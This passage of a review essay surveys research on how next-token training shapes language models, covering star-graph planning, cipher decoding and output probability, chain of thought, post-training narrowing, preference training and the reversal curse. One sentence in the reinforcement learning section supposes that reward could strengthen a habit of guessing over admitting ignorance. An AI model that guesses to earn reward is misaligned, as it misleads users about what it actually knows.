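Later work showed that the failure is much easier to avoid than it first appeared. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained small transformers on a continuous supply of new graphs. They still failed on the original task, even with only nine nodes. But several small changes made it learnable with teacher forcing still in place:

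- hiding or replacing some of the true earlier nodes during training
- naming any node on the path as the target, instead of always the last one
- mixing graphs with paths of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees, then testing on stars

Some of these changes leave the shortcut available, so its presence alone can't explain the failure. Frydenlund argues that the original task lacks easier examples. Every path has the same length, so the model must learn the entire procedure at once. If the target is sometimes only one or two connections from the start, the model can learn to trace short paths and then extend the method to longer ones.

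Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one experiment, the models had to list the first and last nodes of every path, in a fixed order, before answering, which involves no choice between paths. They identified which nodes were first and which were last but usually couldn't match them, and only 4 of 80 training runs learned the task. Tracing connections through a shuffled list seems to be hard in itself, partly because this kind of transformer processes each connection without seeing the ones listed after it. The task became learnable when Frydenlund listed each path's connections in their proper order, though still mixed with those of other paths.

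This disproves the claim that models can't learn the task through next-token training, but it doesn't show that they learn it well. All the remedies became less reliable as the number or length of the paths grew, and the tests used at most five paths or 15 nodes. When Frydenlund used a set-up closer to the original, varying the target worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

A slight change to the training objective can also be enough for a model to learn to plan. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict the next token and the one after it from the same true prefix. With half a million examples, these models reached 100% accuracy on a graph with two five-node paths, while models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50%. The models still wrote one token at a time when tested, so doing so doesn't by itself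 prevent planning.

Huang and colleagues then used a tree that branches at every step before the goal, so knowing the previous node is never enough to determine the next. Without the shortcut, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training did better in most cases. They proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, predicting the extra token gives the first layer its own training signal. The first layer learns to locate the goal, and the second then finds the node that leads there. With ordinary training, the signals for the two layers are entangled, and this division of labour is hard to learn.

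The size of the advantage depended heavily on the task. In a number puzzle called Countdown, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 64.9% when the model learned to predict seven tokens ahead. In a logic problem that requires finding true or false values to satisfy a formula, it rose from 10.4% to 87.5%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that multi-token prediction did not solve every star graph it tested. The Belief State Transformer, which learns from text in both directions, began to fail on a graph with seven paths of seven nodes. The paper's own method, which trains a model to predict its next internal state, solved all the graphs.

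The most surprising success still used next-token training, but the models memorised one graph during training instead of reading a new one in each prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on the individual connections of a very large star graph and on the full paths to some of its end nodes. Both Transformers and Mamba models could then find paths to other end nodes, although they had seen those paths only as separate connections.

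The researchers explain this by how the models represent nodes. Each node has a list of numbers that gives it a position in an abstract space, and training placed nodes from the same path near one another, even if they were never directly connected. The model can then choose the first step by finding the candidate closest to the goal, without a long chain of lookups. It is still unclear why training produces this arrangement. The result is limited to a fixed graph that the model has memorised, and for large graphs the model had to learn every connection in both directions. It doesn't show that a model can plan through new information in a prompt, which the original task required.

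### Does low loss guarantee coherence?

Cao and Vempala (December 2025) gave a theoretical reason to expect next-token training to produce coherence over longer stretches in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They consider tests that read the beginning of a document and the next k tokens, then answer yes or no. For example, a test might check whether a calculation is correct. A test's advantage is the difference between how often it answers yes for the model's continuations and how often it does for real ones.

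They prove that if a recurrent neural network (an older design that processes text one token after another) has a suitably chosen size and the lowest next-token loss possible at that size, no test below a certain complexity can do more than slightly better than chance at telling its text from real text. The network has to be larger for more complex tests and longer stretches of text, but the size it needs doesn't depend on the length of the document.

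The proof works by turning any successful test into a better predictor. Suppose a test has an advantage of α. One can multiply the probability of each continuation it flags by e^(−α), then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Applied to suitably spaced stretches of the document, this lowers the average loss per token by at least

α² / (4k)

A somewhat larger network can build this correction into its own predictions. So if making the network larger barely reduces the lowest possible loss, no test can have a large advantage. Minimising the loss is enough to rule out such a test, even if nobody knows what it would be.

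This differs from the accumulation argument because it concerns a model that has already reached the minimum loss, and the loss must be extremely close to that minimum. For a test with an advantage of 0.1 over 50 tokens, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.00005 nats per token, which a real training run could easily miss. Cao and Vempala don't show that ordinary training reaches the minimum, and on the star graph it doesn't. When the graph has two paths, about half of the model's answers would fail a simple test of whether the path ends at the goal, and correcting them would lower the loss.

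In the theorem, each stretch also follows a beginning taken from a real document, so the result doesn't directly cover stretches that follow the model's own mistakes, where Sinha and colleagues found further errors. The proof covers only recurrent networks, and the network it describes may need computation that grows exponentially with k.

Writing from left to right probably makes some tasks harder, however good the training. One example is writing documents that give a large number followed by its prime factors. A program can easily check such a document by testing that the factors are prime and multiplying them. But completing one from the large number alone requires factoring it, which computer scientists believe is impractical for large enough numbers. A program that could write in any order would avoid this by choosing the primes first, multiplying them and putting the product at the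 front.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Experiments on a model's internals provide more direct evidence of planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have started this line without a plan and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

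The researchers found internal activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". The change also affected the words leading up to the ending, so the model was using the planned word to shape the line.

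This refutes the strong claim that a system that writes one token at a time can't choose a later word before writing the words that lead up to it. It doesn't show that the model can plan a proof or a plot, since a line of verse is only a few words long. It also doesn't show that next-token training taught the model to plan, because Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training and the researchers didn't compare it with its base model.

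Even so, next-token training could plausibly teach this kind of planning. Planning for "rabbit" helps a model predict "starving" and the other words before "rabbit", which lowers the loss at several positions. Rhyming lines also vary in length, and the rhyme is easier to predict near the end of a line than at the beginning. So poetry may contain the easier versions of the task that, according to Frydenlund, the star graph lacks.

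## Do reasoning and reinforcement learning remove the bias?

Most of the cipher results so far come from models that answered immediately. Writing out intermediate steps first, called a chain of thought, should weaken the influence of the prior. Once a model has correctly written o, w and l on separate lines, it only has to join them, so it seems unlikely to write "own" instead. Developers now also train models to reason this way with reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer even when it is improbable as text.

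### Decoding one letter at a time

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B decode single words letter by letter. They chose this task because different ways of solving it should produce different patterns of accuracy. Every word had seven letters and two tokens. The words covered five levels of probability, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", and the researchers enciphered them with all 25 possible shifts.

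| How a model might decode | Expected pattern | GPT-4's results |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule exactly | 100% on every shift | 32% on average |
| Apply the rule with occasional slips | Lower accuracy when letters must move further | Fell from a shift of 1 to 12, recovered toward 25 |
| Recall familiar ciphers | A peak at a shift of 13 | A peak at 13 |
| Lean on the prior | Higher accuracy on probable words | 70% on the most probable and 26% on the least, at a shift of 13 |

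Accuracy recovered on large shifts because moving back 25 letters is the same as moving forward one. GPT-4's errors support this reading, since many of its wrong letters on shifts of 20 to 23 were the right short distance away but in the wrong direction. The other two models showed broadly the same trends. A regression on GPT-4's answers found separate effects for the probability of the word, the frequency of the shift in web text and the number of places each letter had to move. The probability of the enciphered text had no significant effect.

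Writing out the steps therefore helped a great deal, since GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts without them, but it didn't remove the influence of the prior. To locate that influence, Prabhakar and colleagues compared the letters in GPT-4's steps with its final answer. Each row below covers 100 words.

| Shift and type of word | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
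|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, improbable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13, probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, improbable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 wrote correct steps for 16 words in each group. The whole difference between 70% and 26% arose when it turned those steps into an answer. If the answer was a common word, the prior often led the model to it despite faulty steps. If the answer was nonsense, the prior could lead to a wrong answer despite correct steps. For example, a model might read S, T, A, Z and write "STAY". Prabhakar and colleagues write that final answers were generally less accurate than the steps, but this holds for only one of these four groups.

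GPT-4 also recovered from faulty steps more often at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 4. The researchers suggest that at the familiar shift of 13, it could also produce the answer directly from memory.

GPT-4 was almost perfect when the same task used sequences of numbers instead of letters, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle. But that version removed two difficulties at once, since it needed no conversion between letters and positions and had no familiar words that GPT-4 might produce instead of the correct answer. A third prompt supplied the position of every letter and had GPT-4 do the arithmetic before converting back. Accuracy was higher than with plain letter-by-letter decoding, but still peaked at a shift of 13.

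In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 to work through the letters but write an asterisk in place of each one. Its accuracy fell to about the level of direct answers. The steps seem to help because they become part of the text from which the model predicts its answer, which makes the right word a more probable continuation. On this account, a chain of thought still relies on next-token prediction to reach the answer.

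### The test of o1-preview

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview, released in September 2024, to reason before answering. Users could see how many tokens the reasoning took but not the reasoning itself. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the model many of the tests they had earlier given to GPT-4.

Output probability still affected o1-preview's accuracy. On shift ciphers, the model decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It also did better on probable answers when decoding Pig Latin, reversing lists of words and swapping articles. It was often more accurate than earlier models, especially at swapping articles. On all four tasks, it tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

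The effect of task frequency mostly disappeared in the first tests of o1-preview. GPT-4 had been far better at forming acronyms from first letters than from second letters, but o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. It also did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the other four tasks. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder.

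For sorting, they used only words beginning with i, which forces a model to compare later letters. The gap reappeared, and o1-preview did substantially better in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order. For ciphers, they compared shifts of 13 and 12 on sentences of different probability. On probable sentences, o1-preview was about equally accurate with both shifts, but on less probable ones it did better with 13, the more common shift.

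Reasoning length followed a similar pattern on some of the original tasks. The model used far more tokens on the rare version of the cipher and acronym tasks than on the common version, even though its accuracy was almost the same on both. On the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number for both versions.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the prior could have survived. It could affect each line of hidden reasoning while the model writes it, as it affected GPT-4's answers in the letter-by-letter test. It could also lead the model to choose one line of reasoning over another because its conclusion looks more plausible. Neither is easy to check when the reasoning is hidden.

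### Higher accuracy or a smaller effect?

A model can become more accurate while its accuracy still depends just as much on how probable the answer is. The gap between o1-preview's best and worst cipher scores was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4 when it answered directly. If the probable and improbable test sentences both averaged about 20 tokens, o1-preview's scores correspond to errors in about 0.4% of tokens on probable sentences and 3.8% on improbable ones, a ninefold difference. The same calculation gives a threefold difference for GPT-4. By this rough measure, o1-preview made fewer errors than GPT-4 on both kinds of sentence, but its error rate depended more on probability.

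When scores are near 100%, a difference between probable and improbable words is hard to see. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails on 0.2% of probable words and 1% of improbable ones. It is five times as likely to fail on an improbable word, but its accuracies are 99.8% and 99%. In a test with 100 improbable words, it would have a 37% chance of making no mistakes. Perfect scores on both kinds of word would therefore show that the model is good at the task, but its prior could still affect how often it fails.

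*STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports cipher scores for some later models, tested on 25 words for each of the 25 shifts. When simply asked to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44% of the words and GPT-4o about 80%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model released after o1-preview, scored 93.6% at its lowest reasoning effort setting and 98.4% (ten errors in 625 words) at its highest.

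These results show a large improvement in accuracy, but they can't show whether the prior's influence shrank. Chen and colleagues used only words from the highest of Prabhakar and colleagues' five probability levels, and the prior helps on such words. Not every failure is evidence of the prior's influence, either. A different prompt cut o3-mini's score at the highest setting to 25%, largely because the model no longer gave its answers in the required format. GPT-4o made some of its errors by confusing the positions of s and t in the alphabet.

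Neither study tested a frontier model from 2026, so they don't show how much the effect has shrunk since o1-preview. A useful replication would use messages long or strange enough to produce errors, match probable and improbable answers for length, and report reasoning length as well as accuracy.

### When a first guess conflicts with the reasoning

Measuring how long models reason has revealed another influence that measuring accuracy misses. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning and made it answer at once to find its immediate guess. They did this 64 times per question and compared the guesses with the answer the model reached after normal reasoning.

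One of their tasks was to count how often a letter occurs in a word, with the question in Chinese. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 99.2% of questions after reasoning, but a majority vote of its immediate guesses was right on only 55.8%. The researchers divided the questions in half by how far the guesses were from the reasoned answer. DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 557 tokens on the half with closer guesses and 736 on the other half, 32% more. The same pattern appeared in two other reasoning models and in tests on logic puzzles and competition mathematics.

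Dang and colleagues found little difference between questions with good and bad guesses in how long a model took to reach its first answer. The extra reasoning on questions with bad guesses came afterwards, when the model kept checking and reconsidering an answer it already had. This makes it less likely that bad guesses and longer reasoning occur together simply because the questions are harder.

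They also intervened in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. As soon as the model reached its first answer, they deleted the question from the prompt, so it had to decide from its reasoning alone whether to continue. This cut the remaining reasoning by 31% to 54%. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose, though the largest rise, from 36.7% to 46.7% on a 2025 mathematics competition, was only three more problems out of 30. The model's reasoning grew longer when they trained it toward wrong guesses and shorter when they trained it toward right ones. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the question after each answer and in effect compares its result with the first guess.

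This could explain why o1-preview reasoned for longer when the answer was improbable, since a guess based on the prior would conflict with the decoded text more often. But Dang and colleagues didn't test whether the first guess is the more probable piece of text. It might instead be a rough estimate, like the one a person makes before counting, which would be little evidence about the effects of next-token training.

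### How post-training narrows the choice of words

Post-training can also add bias of its own. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many continuations a model treats as plausible, using a quantity called the branching factor:

branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

This is the effective support size from the earlier discussion of ambiguity, averaged over a whole text. A value of 1 would mean that only one next token was possible at every step. Yang and colleagues estimated this average from 50 outputs per prompt, after excluding the least likely tokens at each step.

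In the Llama models studied, instruction-tuned versions had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base versions. The difference was greatest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. A model that chooses one token 95% of the time and another 5% of the time has a branching factor of about 1.2. Changing the decoding rule has little effect when there is so little choice between tokens.

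Narrowing can be appropriate. In a cipher message, only one continuation is right at each step, so the ideal branching factor is 1. Narrowing does harm when it removes the right answer along with the wrong ones, or when a task calls for variety.

The branching factor also tended to fall as a model wrote, in both base and tuned versions. Yang and colleagues treat this as a separate effect, in which the text already written limits what can plausibly follow. They could temporarily reverse it by inserting unexpected text. Because of this narrowing, few alternatives remain by the time a long chain of thought reaches the final answer, so repeated attempts agree more often, possibly on a wrong answer.

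Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly steers a model toward narrow paths that already exist in the base model. When they started a base model's answer with a few words in the style of a tuned model, the base model's branching factor fell quickly. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, took short stories from two families of 7-billion-parameter models at each stage of training and measured how surprising they were to the other family's base model. Post-training lowered the surprise per token by 7% to 9% in one family and by about 24% in the other, and nearly all of the drop came with instruction tuning.

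Instruction tuning uses log loss, so the narrowing in these models did not depend on a reward. The examples may matter more than the method. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a lighthouse and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow output. A model can start too varied or not varied enough for its target, and tuning on suitable examples can correct either problem.

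### What human raters reward

Preference training has a more specific way to favour probable text, because people may simply like it better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model a rater's score as

score = true quality + α × log P(response)

where P(response) is the probability that a base model gives the response. If α is above zero, raters prefer the more probable of two equally good responses. To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct, and compared their ratings for helpfulness. They found an α of 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

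The effect on the trained model follows from the usual set-up for preference training, which rewards high scores but charges a penalty for drifting from the base model. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best strategy is

new probability ∝ P(response)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When many responses are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them. This leaves the power distribution from Karan and Du's experiments, which makes probable responses even more probable. If α and β are both 0.5, γ is 2, and a 70/30 split between two equally good jokes becomes 84/16.

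When a typical answer is wrong, it usually has lower quality, so typicality and quality favour different answers. In the earlier cipher example, the model favoured "own" over the correct "owl" by about 6 to 1. Suppose the correct answer's quality is one point higher and β is again 0.5. Without typicality bias, preference training would put "owl" ahead by 1.2 to 1. With an α of 0.5, it would leave "own" ahead by 5 to 1. The model would still favour the wrong answer, even if raters could recognise the correct one, because they also liked familiar text.

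The measured values of α don't show how strong this effect is in practice, because Zhang and colleagues calculated them from the average log probability per token, whereas the formula applies to whole responses. Also, one of two equally correct responses can be more helpful because it is clearer, and clear writing may be more probable too, so some of the apparent bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity.

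Much of the base model's variety seems to survive this training. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two thirds of it in creative writing by asking for several responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. In another test, models asked to name an American state kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. When the prompt asked for a distribution, Claude 4 Sonnet's answers were, on average, close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text. That is good for reproducing the variety of text, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted states in equal proportions.

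Developers increasingly use language models as raters, which could strengthen the preference for predictable text if models learn to favour it as they learn to write it. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign of this. When models were asked which of two stories was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, they couldn't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

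### When rewards favour the rarer solution

An automatic check on a mathematical answer gives every correct answer the same score, however unusual its text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains how using this score as a reward can undo a preference left by next-token training.

In their main task, a model receives a list of values, each +1 or −1, and must give their product. Some training examples contain only the answer. Others also contain the running product after each value, which makes every step easy. Without these steps, the task is extremely hard to learn, so a model that skips them can only guess.

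Suppose a quarter of the examples show the steps. Log loss leads the model to match that proportion, so when sampled it writes a long, correct solution 25% of the time. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time, for an overall accuracy of 62.5%. Greedy decoding does worse. Long solutions begin by copying the first value, and half of the guesses also match that value, so it is the most probable first token, at 62.5%. After that token, the model has a 40% probability of continuing and a 60% probability of stopping. Greedy decoding therefore stops, leaving an answer that looks complete but is right only half the time.

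The result changes when long solutions make up more than a third of the examples, because continuing is then more probable than stopping. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified model and found about the same threshold in transformers.

Reinforcement learning can raise the proportion of long solutions. In the simplest version, the model generates answers and trains only on the correct ones. All of its long solutions are correct, but only half of its guesses are, so the odds of a long solution double in each round. Starting from 25%, one round brings the proportion to 40%, which is enough for greedy decoding to succeed. A model starting from 1% needs six rounds. In an experiment with lists of 50 values, transformers were still guessing after about ten million training examples, a quarter of which showed the steps. Brief reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy to 100%,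 and their answers grew longer.

The pattern held in less artificial settings. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a small Llama model on school mathematics problems, only 5% of them with worked solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained on worked solutions to all of them, and then higher. But reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes produces correct solutions to reward. When 10% of the examples for multiplying seven-digit numbers showed the steps, the model never learned from those examples and produced no correct solutions.

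In this theory, the model learns the rare solution during pretraining but uses it in only a minority of its attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes the solution common, because it is more often right and so earns more reward. This may be how o1-preview did so well on rare versions of tasks, although OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training to confirm it. The same process would strengthen a bad habit if that habit earned more reward, as guessing does when a lucky guess scores points and admitting ignorance scores none.

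### Running code instead

McCoy and colleagues suggest that a language model could avoid its sensitivity to probability by writing Python code and having a computer run it, because a program that shifts letters treats "owl" and "own" alike. They didn't test this on o1-preview.

The main argument for giving a model an external calculator is that it changes the task. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that the model then multiplies by copying the calculator's result into its answer, and they cite Jelassi and colleagues, who show that transformers copy well. The calculation no longer depends on the probabilities the model assigns.

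The prior can still affect the result before and after the program runs. The model has to write the right shift into the code, where 13 may be a more probable number than 12. It must also copy the enciphered message exactly, although such text is unusual. If the model then reports the output in its own words, it may correct what looks like a mistake, as GPT-4 sometimes did after writing correct steps in the letter-by-letter test. Copying a whole word from the output should be easier than assembling it from separate letters, and software can avoid miscopied output by showing it directly to the user.

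Code also helps only when someone can state the procedure and supply the input. A program can decode a message or count the items in a list, but it can't calculate a dog's medication dose if nobody has given the dog's weight.

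## Is the training objective the real cause?

McCoy and colleagues explain a system by the problem that shaped it, an approach they call teleological explanation. On this view, a text predictor should struggle with ciphers while Python code should not, and they count the success of code on their tasks as support. They draw a comparison with biology. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, and biologists attribute some human back pain to walking on two. A model that learned to predict Internet text may likewise have quirks that its current task alone doesn't explain.

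The best argument for the approach is that it helped the researchers work out what to test. Someone checking whether a model can decode a cipher would probably write a few messages and count the right answers. They would have no reason to ask whether "owl" is harder to decode than "own", because people don't normally describe the task in terms of how probable the message is. McCoy and colleagues derived that question from the training problem, and the answer was mostly as they predicted. Ku and colleagues add that the objective is a sensible starting point because people wrote it down explicitly, unlike the procedures that the network learned. Among the confirmed predictions, they cite GPT-4's accuracy at counting letters, which was 97% when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29.

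However, a confirmed prediction supports every theory that makes it, and next-token training is not the only theory that predicts these results.

### What shaped a model and how it works

One objection is that people confuse the process that built a system with the way the system works. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes this case by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. The essay also cites predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns largely by predicting what it will sense next. If that theory is right, people are predictors in much the same sense as language models.

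The essay illustrates what prediction can produce with Anthropic's research on how Claude decides where to break a line of text. Claude represents its position in the line as a curve in a six-dimensional space and compares lengths by rotating such curves. Nobody could have predicted this mechanism from the formula for log loss.

This argument is a good reply to the claim that a model is "just" a next-token predictor and therefore can't reason. McCoy and colleagues make a different claim, about which answers a model is more likely to get wrong. Next-token training could influence those errors even if the model doesn't represent the training objective, just as a spine can ache because of its evolutionary history without containing any representation of walking on four legs.

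The objection does show that reasoning from a goal can mislead. The essay mentions a monk who takes a vow of celibacy even though his brain evolved to promote reproduction. Someone who knew only what evolution had favoured would not have predicted the vow. Similarly, in the star-graph task, log loss favoured planning, but training produced models that guessed. McCoy and colleagues accept that explanations of this kind can be incomplete or misleading, so each prediction needs its own test.

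### Writing in order

A second complaint is that "next-token predictor" describes anything that produces words in order, including a mathematician dictating a proof. If the label means only that, it can't explain why a model writes "own" instead of "owl".

The label "next-token predictor" is informative when it describes what training rewarded, not how the model writes. A model trained with reinforcement learning still writes one token at a time, even though that training rewarded whole answers. McCoy and colleagues' explanation depends on how a model was trained, so it would be wrong to apply it to a model just because it writes from left to right.

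Even the left-to-right direction of writing comes from the order in which developers present the text, not from the loss. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) points out that next-token prediction works equally well on text with its tokens in reverse order. It cites studies in which models trained from scratch on reversed text matched the learning curves of models trained on text in its normal order.

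### Would any learner do the same?

Almost any learner improves with practice, so a system that has seen many more messages encoded with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 should decode the first kind better, whatever its training objective. McCoy and colleagues also expect any system that learns from statistics to be sensitive to how common a task is, and any system that models the distribution of text to be sensitive to how probable a text is. Their control with number sorting made it unlikely that sorting in reverse order is inherently harder, but it can't show that next-token training in particular makes frequency matter.

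The training objective therefore matters less than the title *Embers of Autoregression* suggests. A network could learn to decode ciphers from random strings of letters with the same next-token loss, and nothing in its training would favor "own" over "owl". The preference requires training on ordinary text, and a model trained on ordinary text with some other loss might have it too.

To isolate the effect of the objective, an experimenter would train two networks on the same data with different objectives and keep everything else equal, including size, amount of training and decoding. This is hard to do exactly. For example, an objective that hides words in the middle of a sentence works best with a network that can read the text on both sides of the gap, so the experimenter usually changes the network too.

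### The reversal curse

Researchers have made this comparison most carefully for the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. For example, a model trained on their invented fact that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey through Time" may be able to say what she directed but not who directed the film. When the fact is in the prompt, strong models can often reverse it, so the difficulty is in retrieving what they learned in training.

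Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, show how next-token training leads to the reversal curse in a one-layer network. Such a network in effect stores a table whose entries record how strongly the presence of one token supports predicting another. Training on "A is B" increases the entry for predicting B after seeing A. The reverse question needs the entry for predicting A after seeing B, which training never changes because B hasn't appeared yet when the model predicts A. For a text of two tokens, they prove that the probability of the forward answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer stays at chance, or one divided by the vocabulary size.

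Masked diffusion models instead learn to predict randomly blanked-out tokens from the text on both sides. When a blank comes before "is B", the model has to predict A from B, which is the link needed to answer the reverse question. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds.

Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models of two kinds, ordinary and diffusion, on the same artificial data. Each sequence contained a lowercase letter, its capital somewhere later, and zeros everywhere else. With sequences of 10 to 40 tokens, the ordinary model was at least 99.8% accurate in the trained order and scored 0% in the reverse order. The diffusion model scored 97% to 99% in the trained order and 34% to 56% in reverse.

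They also fine-tuned larger existing models on facts in one direction only. The table gives the models' accuracy in the other direction. On T-REx, a collection of general facts about named things, every model recalled at least 83% of the facts in the trained direction.

| Model | Type | Trained parent to child | Trained child to parent | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
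| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next-token | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Next-token | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Next-token, built for reasoning | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

These models also differ in their pretraining data, so the objective may not account for the whole gap. Dream is the most informative case because its developers converted it from an ordinary next-token model. Its scores suggest that changing the objective late in training can remove much of the curse. Jeon and colleagues suggest that leftover effects of the original training may explain Dream's weaker result on T-REx, but they didn't test this.

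### The same objective with a different network

Changing the training objective isn't enough by itself to make a model recall facts in an untrained order. A model that has learned to fill the blank in "___ is B" has seen B to the right of the blank, but in "B is ___" B is on the left. Whether the model can apply what it learned to the second form depends on how the network represents position. Jeon and colleagues changed only the position representation in their one-layer diffusion model and measured accuracy in the untrained order.

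| How the network represents position | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| RoPE (relative positions) | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi (relative positions) | 99.8% | 99.5% |

With absolute positions, the network mixes a token's position into its representation, so what the network learns about a token in one position only partly applies in others. The two relative-position methods affect how much attention a token receives but not the information it contributes.

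The table also complicates the comparison with next-token training. The ordinary one-layer model followed the design of GPT-2, which normally uses learned absolute positions. If this model did too, the fairest comparison at 10 tokens is between 0% and 11.5%, not between 0% and 43.1%.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) showed more precisely what the objective contributes in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. In their simplest test, small networks learned nearly 40,000 statements about 1,000 invented entities. Most facts appeared in both directions, but 200 appeared only as "A > B", and the networks had to complete the reverse. A network trained to predict the next token scored close to zero, even though it had seen thousands of other facts in both directions. A network trained to fill in blanks scored 100%.

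The researchers then trained the same kind of network without ever blanking out A. It could still read in both directions, but it never had to predict A from B, and its score fell to 0%. The same happened on the two other sets of facts where they could run this test. The model therefore needs training on the prediction the question requires, not just the ability to read in both directions.

### The same objective with different data

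A model can get that practice without a new loss. Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested a method that puts a copy of each statement, with some words blanked out, before the full statement, and trains an ordinary left-to-right model to predict the full statement. Because B is visible in the first copy, the model can use it to predict A. This method scored 99.5% on the simplest test, 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. Coda-Forno and colleagues treat it as a new training objective, but the loss is still next-token prediction, so it could equally be called a change of data.

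Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the data in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They added statements that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and never trained the model on a reversed fact. A pretrained model with one billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reversal questions correctly, compared with almost none when it was trained on the forward facts alone.

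They prove their explanation for a one-layer network. Many tables of token links fit the training facts equally well, and training tends toward a mathematically simple one. Training on forward facts alone leaves the reverse entries empty. The extra statements require links from A to A and from B to B, and the simplest table with these links and the forward ones also links B to A. The proof assumes that the network already represents a relation and its inverse, such as "husband" and "wife", as exact opposites.

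Next-token training on plain forward statements reliably produces the reversal curse, but the objective causes it only in combination with the data and the network. Even a model that answers the reverse question may not treat the two directions as one fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the networks that succeeded and found that the internal states for "A > B" and its reverse were far apart, as if the networks had stored two separate facts.

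### Predicting more than one word

Multi-token prediction gives cleaner evidence about planning. In the star-graph experiment by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, training a model to predict one extra token was enough to remove the planning failure, though only on small artificial graphs.

Changing the target to a concept has had less clear effects. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, object that next-token training penalises a model for predicting "mom" when the text has "mother". For each noun, they collected a set of alternatives and trained the model to maximise

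average of log P(word) over all the words in the set

Suppose writers use "mother" 70% of the time in some context, "mom" 20% and "mommy" 10%. The best prediction is 70/20/10 under ordinary log loss but one third each under the new loss, which removes the advantage of the more common word. This could make wording more varied, but it would not make "owl" more likely relative to "own", because those words don't share a meaning. The synonym sets were also loose, with "pie" and "cookie" given as synonyms of "cake".

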